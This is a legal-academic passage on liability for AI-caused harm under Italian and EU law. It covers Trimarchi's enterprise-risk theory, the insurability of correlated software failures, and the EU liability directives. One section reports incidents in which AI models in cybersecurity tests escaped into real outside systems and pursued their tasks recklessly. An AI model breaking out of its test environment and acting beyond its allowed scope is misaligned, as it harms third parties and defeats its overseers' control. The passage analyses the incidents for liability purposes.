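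Crudeli rejects article 2051 on two grounds, neither of which is strong. The first is that the article presupposes a dangerous thing, but the Court of Cassation held in 2012 that the thing need not be dangerous. The second is that a deployer could easily prove a fortuitous event because nobody understands how the system works. But a fortuitous event must come from outside the system, and an unexplained output comes from the system itself. Trimarchi's test leads to the same result, since occasional bad recommendations are part of the typical risk of using a recommendation system.

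Lack of control is a more serious obstacle to applying article 2051. In November 2025 the Court of Cassation repeated that a custodian must have effective control of the thing and the power to remove dangers that arise. If the hospital uses software that runs on the producer's servers, it can stop using the software but probably cannot inspect or correct it. For this reason, Bonamini doubts that users of AI are always custodians, and Barcellona leaves the article only a very limited role.

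French law has sometimes dealt with this problem by dividing custody. The owner is liable for a thing's internal structure, and whoever uses and directs it is liable for its behaviour. The division makes sense when an expert can tell which of the two failed. In the hospital case nobody can, so a patient who had to choose between the producer and the hospital might lose against both. Joint liability would help only if the court had first found both liable.

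The hospital could also argue that the doctor's prescription, not the software, caused the injury. A 2022 Cassation decision applies article 2051 even where a human act sets off a harmful process in the thing. Here the order is reversed, because a person carried out the software's recommendation. The patient's case would be stronger if the system controlled an infusion pump directly.

### Whether the Code contains a general principle

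If article 2051 is strict and article 2050 only presumes fault, the Code does not consistently place the heavier burden on organised businesses. A pensioner whose household robot trips a visitor would face strict liability, while a hospital that makes thousands of AI-assisted decisions could face only a presumption of fault because its activity is dangerous. Under Trimarchi's distinction between economic and biological activities, the hospital would face the strict rule and the pensioner the milder one.

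The conflict is smaller in practice because a victim can rely on both articles, as Procida Mirabelli di Lauro points out, and because the 2025 decisions bring article 2050 closer to strict liability. But those decisions concern only article 2050, and a court can follow them without a general principle that businesses pay for the risks they create. The differences between the articles also make such a principle hard to derive from the Code.

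Salanitro looks for an alternative in rules derived from EU law, including the right to damages for unlawful processing of personal data. Those rules give courts a more recent legislative basis than the 1942 Code. But each has its own scope, and an injury from an AI system may fall outside all of them.

Italian courts have rarely tested any of this on AI. The decisions Bonamini discusses concern matters such as lawyers filing AI-written pleadings and algorithms assigning teachers to schools. None of them awards compensation for a physical injury.

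### What Italian writers on AI cite Trimarchi for

Three of these authors cite Trimarchi directly, but for different points.

| Author | What the citation supports |
| --- | --- |
| Procida Mirabelli di Lauro | No category lies between fault and strict liability; article 2050 is strict liability for avoidable risk |
| Bonamini | Businesses can be strictly liable for lawful risks; article 2050 covers avoidable risk; a custodian must be able to govern the risk of the thing |
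| Crudeli | Enterprise risk is a reason for employers' liability |

In these passages, the authors cite Trimarchi as an authority on the Code and apply it to AI themselves. Bonamini cites Barcellona and Cesare Salvi to support his conclusion that article 2050 should be the central rule for risky uses of AI. Procida Mirabelli di Lauro also favours a general enterprise liability for autonomous software, but on that point he cites the German scholar Gerhard Wagner. To support treating the hospital as a strictly liable enterprise, he cites Andrea Amidei, an Italian writer on AI and medical liability. Those two arguments resemble Trimarchi's but do not rely on him.

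These writers also cite Trimarchi in support of conclusions that differ from his. Procida Mirabelli di Lauro takes from him the idea that article 2050 is strict, then follows the courts in allowing a much narrower defence than Trimarchi did. Bonamini cites him both for and against the patient, since the passage on custody supports Bonamini's doubts about article 2051. Crudeli cites Trimarchi's later book for the idea that employers should pay because they are better able to, although Trimarchi rejected wealth as a basis for liability.

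### Insurance, no-fault compensation and the 2025 AI law

Procida Mirabelli di Lauro thinks compensating victims matters most. Ideally, he would replace private liability insurance for personal injury with a general social security scheme financed by taxes. New Zealand introduced a broad accident scheme in 1974. He cites older estimates that for every dollar a victim received, liability insurers spent another 85 cents on running the system, and that for defective products in the United States they spent $1.25.

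Without such a scheme, he favours compulsory liability insurance for medical robots and self-driving vehicles, with liability that hardly depends on fault. The alternative would be for every patient to insure against harm from the hospital's machines. He criticises the Italian system because hospitals must have cover but insurers need not offer it. Many insurers have left the market, and premiums have risen sharply.

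Bonamini proposes adding no-fault compensation to liability for injuries where the victim has little chance of identifying who is responsible. The money could come from the state or from those who carry on the risky activity. The choice matters for Trimarchi's theory because a tax-funded scheme would pay the patient but leave the hospital with no reason to choose a safer system. A levy on hospitals could preserve that reason if it rose with the number of injuries their systems caused.

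Italy's AI law, no. 132 of 23 September 2025, does not settle who should pay for harm caused by AI. It requires hospitals to tell patients when they use AI, and it calls for healthcare AI systems to be checked and updated regularly to reduce errors. Bonamini infers from this that the legislature recognises a potential risk in medical AI, which gives some support to applying article 2050.

Article 24 of the law delegates power over compensation to the government and instructs it to provide ways of protecting injured people, which may include special rules on the burden of proof that take account of the AI Act's risk categories. Special rules on proof could help a patient who cannot prove that the dose caused her injury, which strict liability alone would not do. But article 24 does not require strict liability, so a decree could comply with it and still allow a careful hospital to avoid paying.

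## Whether AI risk can be calculated and insured, and what EU law provides

The hospital with the dosing system expects about five serious injuries a year, although nobody can tell in advance which recommendations will cause them. Trimarchi's theory requires only the yearly figure, so an AI system's risk can be calculated even if its individual outputs are unpredictable.

This works if the error rate stays fairly steady and the errors are largely independent. Software can break both conditions because its producer can change every copy at the same time.

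### Two systems with the same expected loss

Suppose two firms each run an AI system with an expected loss of €200,000 a year. The first firm's system makes an average of ten independent errors a year, and each costs €20,000. The second firm's system normally makes no errors, but each year there is a one-in-1,000 chance that a faulty update will cause 10,000 errors at once, each also costing €20,000.

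| | Steady system | Fragile system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss per year | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Loss in most years | €100,000 to €300,000 | Nothing |
| Loss in a very bad year | About €400,000 | €200 million |
| Standard deviation (a measure of how far losses stray from the average) | About €63,000 | About €6.3 million |

An insurer covering the steady system needs about €200,000 in reserve, on top of the expected loss, to get through a very bad year. If holding reserves costs 5 per cent a year, this adds €10,000 to the premium. An insurer covering only the fragile system would need nearly €200 million in reserve. Holding it would cost about €10 million a year, which is fifty times the expected loss and more than most firms would pay.

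Insurers normally get round this problem by selling many policies. If 1,000 firms with steady systems buy cover, the insurer expects to pay €200 million a year and will rarely be wrong by more than a few million. With 1,000 fragile systems that fail independently, the expected payout is the same, but the insurer has a 37 per cent chance of paying nothing and a 26 per cent chance of paying at least €400 million. If all 1,000 firms use the same system and receive the same update, pooling doesn't help, and the insurer will probably collect premiums for centuries and then owe €200 billion.

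The one-in-1,000 figure is also much harder to establish than the ten errors a year. After five years the steady system has made about fifty errors, enough to estimate its rate to within about 15 per cent. The insurer can learn very little from ten years without a faulty update, because such a run would be 90 per cent likely even if the true chance were one in 100, which would make the expected loss €2 million a year. The producer would have replaced the software long before there was enough experience to establish the true chance.

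Strict liability could still do some good here. The producer could release each update to 1 per cent of users first and stop if errors appeared, which would cut the worst loss to €2 million and the expected loss to €2,000 a year. But a firm with €5 million in assets can't lose more than that, so without insurance its own expected cost from releasing updates to everyone at once is only €5,000 a year. Releasing them in stages would save the firm about €3,000 a year and society €198,000.

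### What insurers cover and exclude

Some insurers have become wary of AI for much the same reason. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions. In the same report, an executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

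Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The exclusions are optional, so insurers can still cover the risk.

Others have begun to sell specialised cover. In spring 2025 a company called Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London for businesses whose AI tools perform worse than expected. The Financial Times gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95 to 85 per cent. Such a policy depends on measuring the error rate before cover begins, so it suits the steady system much better than the fragile one.

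Insurers often exclude a new risk from general policies until they have enough claims to price it separately, as they did with cyberattacks, so the exclusions don't prove that AI risk is uninsurable. But for now the exclusions give Trimarchi's theory only partial support, because the theory depends on insurers covering the risk and charging less for safer systems.

### AI models that broke out of their tests

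In the summer of 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

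Under Trimarchi's theory, the company would avoid liability only if the break-ins fell outside the typical risk of its activity, and they seem to fall well within it. A firm that has capable models practise hacking can expect one to escape its test environment occasionally, just as a factory with boilers can expect a boiler to burst. Configuration mistakes are also the kind of employee error that Trimarchi considered central to enterprise risk. The company decides which models to test, which tools to give them and whether any route to the internet exists.

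The risk was less clearly calculable. Before these incidents, a company had almost no record for estimating how often they would happen, and four cases are a poor guide to how later models will behave. But Trimarchi excluded from strict liability accidents of a kind that nobody could foresee, and laboratories isolate their tests because they foresee this kind. His theory therefore favours making the company pay, even if an insurer could only guess at the premium.

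### Bertolini's single operator

Andrea Bertolini, who teaches private law in Pisa, has proposed a rule for the EU that closely resembles Trimarchi's. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, Bertolini (2020) would impose strict liability on whoever is best placed to identify a risk, reduce it and manage its cost. Depending on the technology, this might be the operator of a drone, the hospital that uses a diagnostic system, or the producer or owner of a driverless car.

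The victim would have one obvious person to sue. Bertolini compares this with European consumer law, under which a buyer can take faulty goods back to the shop, which can then recover its costs from the manufacturer.

Bertolini (2025), in a second study also titled *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, applies the idea to systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. He defines the operator as the person who controls the system and benefits from it. An operator could escape liability only by proving *force majeure*, an overwhelming outside event, and not by proving care or blaming the system's autonomy. He would also accept, and prefers, a version that matches the AI Act by making the provider and the deployer each strictly liable for their own activity.

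He chooses one defendant mainly because the cause of an accident can be uncertain. He imagines a man with an AI-controlled prosthetic arm who drives off the road and dies. The driver may have made a mistake, the arm may have misread his nerve signals, or a technician may have serviced it badly. Joint liability, on which some Italian writers rely for AI, doesn't solve this problem, because a court must first find each defendant liable. If the law made them all liable regardless of the cause, each would have to insure against the whole loss, and society would pay for the same cover several times.

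| Question | Trimarchi | Bertolini in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays? | Whoever controls the general conditions of risk and can turn it into a cost | Whoever controls the AI system and benefits from it |
| Can the victim sue several people? | Yes, if several control parts of the risk | Preferably only one, who can then recover from others |
| Which activities? | Any with some continuity and organisation | Those that use high-risk AI |
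| What ends liability? | An event outside the activity's typical risk | *Force majeure*, and perhaps the victim's own recklessness |
| What is the main purpose? | To make firms count harm as a cost and reduce it | To compensate victims with little litigation |

In the hospital example, both tests point to the hospital, although the patient would still have to prove that the system injured her.

Bertolini and Trimarchi disagree more about prevention. Bertolini finds no evidence that product liability has made producers invest more in safety, and he relies on reputation and safety regulation to do so. Yet he also expects operators to pass the cost of insurance on to customers, making safer products more competitive. This is Trimarchi's mechanism, and it can hardly work if liability has no effect on safety.

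Bertolini's confidence in insurance also needs some qualification. In 2025 he argues that a clear rule lets a business calculate and insure its exposure. But a clear rule settles only who will pay, and an insurer must also know how often the system will fail. In 2020 he had warned that missing data, unknown risks and small markets could make adequate insurance hard to find. In such cases, he wrote, a duty to insure might keep useful technology off the market. As an alternative, he suggested compensation funds financed by producers, service providers, users or the state, usually with limits on damages.

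A cap on compensation makes a disaster easier to insure because victims bear the losses above it. The European Parliament's draft regulation of October 2020, which Bertolini takes as his model in other respects, capped compensation for death and injury at €2 million for each operation of a high-risk system. If the fragile system's update injured 10,000 people and a court treated the update as one operation, each person would receive €200 for a loss of €20,000. Bertolini rejects such caps in his second study, partly because one figure cannot suit both a smart-home device and a driverless car. Having no cap is better for victims, but it leaves the fragile system as hard to insure as before.

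### Whether the European debate draws on Trimarchi

Bertolini's 2020 study does not list Trimarchi in its references. The 2025 study cites his *Rischio e responsabilità oggettiva* once, in a footnote that lists several writers in support of the maxim that whoever enjoys the benefits of a thing should bear its burdens. Trimarchi is an odd authority for this, since he rejected profit as the basis of liability. The footnote does not connect him with the test of control, where his theory and the study are most alike.

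Another footnote in the 2025 study cites Trimarchi's 1964 article on causation. *¡La inteligencia artificial no existe!* (Bertolini 2025), the Spanish translation of a 2022 article, lists the 1964 article in its references but no other work by Trimarchi. These citations show that Bertolini knows Trimarchi's work, but not that he took his proposal from it. Other Italian writing on the EU proposals does trace the risk-management approach to Trimarchi's 1961 book.

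### The withdrawn directive on AI liability

The EU has not adopted Bertolini's rule or any other general rule of strict liability for operators of AI. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have left the basis of liability to national law. It would have helped victims obtain evidence and, under certain conditions, allowed courts to presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output.

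The translator's note to Bertolini's article dates the withdrawal to the Commission's work programme of 11 February 2025. Many members of the European Parliament criticised the decision, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament wants to resurrect AI Liability Directive, with some fundamental changes*. In July, Bertolini still hoped the proposal could be rewritten as a strict-liability rule. He thought adopting it unchanged would be worse than dropping it, because it would complicate national law and make a better European rule harder to pass. But he expected withdrawal to leave businesses with different rules in each member state.

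### The new directive on defective products

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules. Member states must incorporate it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The 1985 rules continue to govern older products.

The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It excludes free and open-source software unless it is supplied commercially. A producer can be liable for a defect that arises after the sale if the defect comes from an update under the producer's control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Courts can order producers to disclose evidence and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

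But the victim can still recover only if the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Suppose the dosing system makes one harmful recommendation in 20,000, while careful doctors make one in 5,000. The producer can argue that a system four times safer than a doctor is not defective. If a court agrees, the patient gets nothing from the producer, although the producer could have predicted her kind of injury and included its cost in the price. Under Trimarchi's theory, the business would pay for this remaining harm.

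The directive also limits claims to natural persons, so a business whose computers an AI model had broken into would have to rely on national law.

### The development-risk defence

The directive keeps the development-risk defence. A producer escapes liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product reached the market or while the producer still controlled it. Member states can remove the defence for particular kinds of product under certain conditions.

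Trimarchi chaired the commission that drafted Italy's 1988 law on defective products, which implemented the earlier directive and included the defence. This doesn't prove that he wanted the defence, since a drafting commission works within limits set by the directive and the government. The provisions are now in the Consumer Code, and Italy must amend them to implement the new directive.

Like Trimarchi's exclusion of incalculable events, the defence spares a business from paying for something it could not have known about. But the defence depends on whether a particular defect could have been discovered, whereas Trimarchi asked whether accidents of that kind belong to the typical risk of the activity. A firm that releases fifty AI systems a year may learn from experience that one or two will have a serious flaw that no available test can find. Under Trimarchi's reasoning, the firm would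 be liable because it can budget for the yearly cost, even though the defence would free it if it proved that each flaw was undiscoverable.

With the fragile system, by contrast, the producer cannot use the defence if ordinary testing would have revealed the fault in the update, however hard it was to calculate the chance that someone would miss it. Trimarchi's theory also favours liability there, because faulty updates are a typical risk of supplying software. But the theory has to rely more on the producer's ability to change its methods than on its ability to insure.

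### No-fault compensation and the search for safer methods

Marchisio (*In support of "no-fault" civil liability rules for artificial intelligence*, 2021) argues against strict liability for producers who have done everything that could be expected of them. He would release producers and programmers from liability if they met scientifically validated standards and nobody shows that they were negligent. A no-fault scheme would compensate the victims.

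He argues that AI systems act independently and can cause harm without any flaw in their design. In his view, no further investment in safety could prevent such harm, so liability would not deter it. Liability would expose producers to unpredictable claims and might drive them from the market. More people would then die if the technology is safer than the people it replaces. Marchisio supports this point with an American estimate that human error causes about 94 per cent of road accidents. The estimate indicates how many accidents driverless cars might prevent, but not how many they would cause.

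Marchisio concedes that liability had not visibly held back AI when he wrote, and he bases his warning mainly on evidence from other industries. He cites research on American makers of small aircraft, whom lawsuits had almost driven out of business. After Congress limited their liability in 1994, they did not appear to spend less on safety, and accidents fell because users took more care. This counts against Trimarchi's theory, but the 1994 act mainly protected manufacturers from claims over aircraft more than eighteen years old. They remained liable for newer aircraft, so they still had a reason to design them safely.

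Marchisio also reasons too quickly from single outputs to the overall rate of harm. The producer of the steady system cannot foresee the next error, but may be able to reduce the number of errors. Suppose a better model would cost €60,000 a year and cut errors from ten to five. Under strict liability, the producer would save €100,000 in damages, so it would adopt the better model. Under Marchisio's rule, a producer that already meets the standard would save nothing, so it would have no financial reason to adopt the model until the standard changes.

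Trimarchi saw the same weakness in article 2050 of the Civil Code. A standard-setting body could keep raising its requirements, but it would often depend on producers to tell it what was possible. Producers would have little reason to make discoveries if they expected each one to become a costly new duty.

Marchisio's proposal is more attractive for the fragile system. A state-backed fund could borrow €200 million after a disaster and recover it over several decades, so victims would not depend on a producer with €5 million in assets. But a producer that met the existing standards would have no financial reason to release its updates in stages unless those standards required it.
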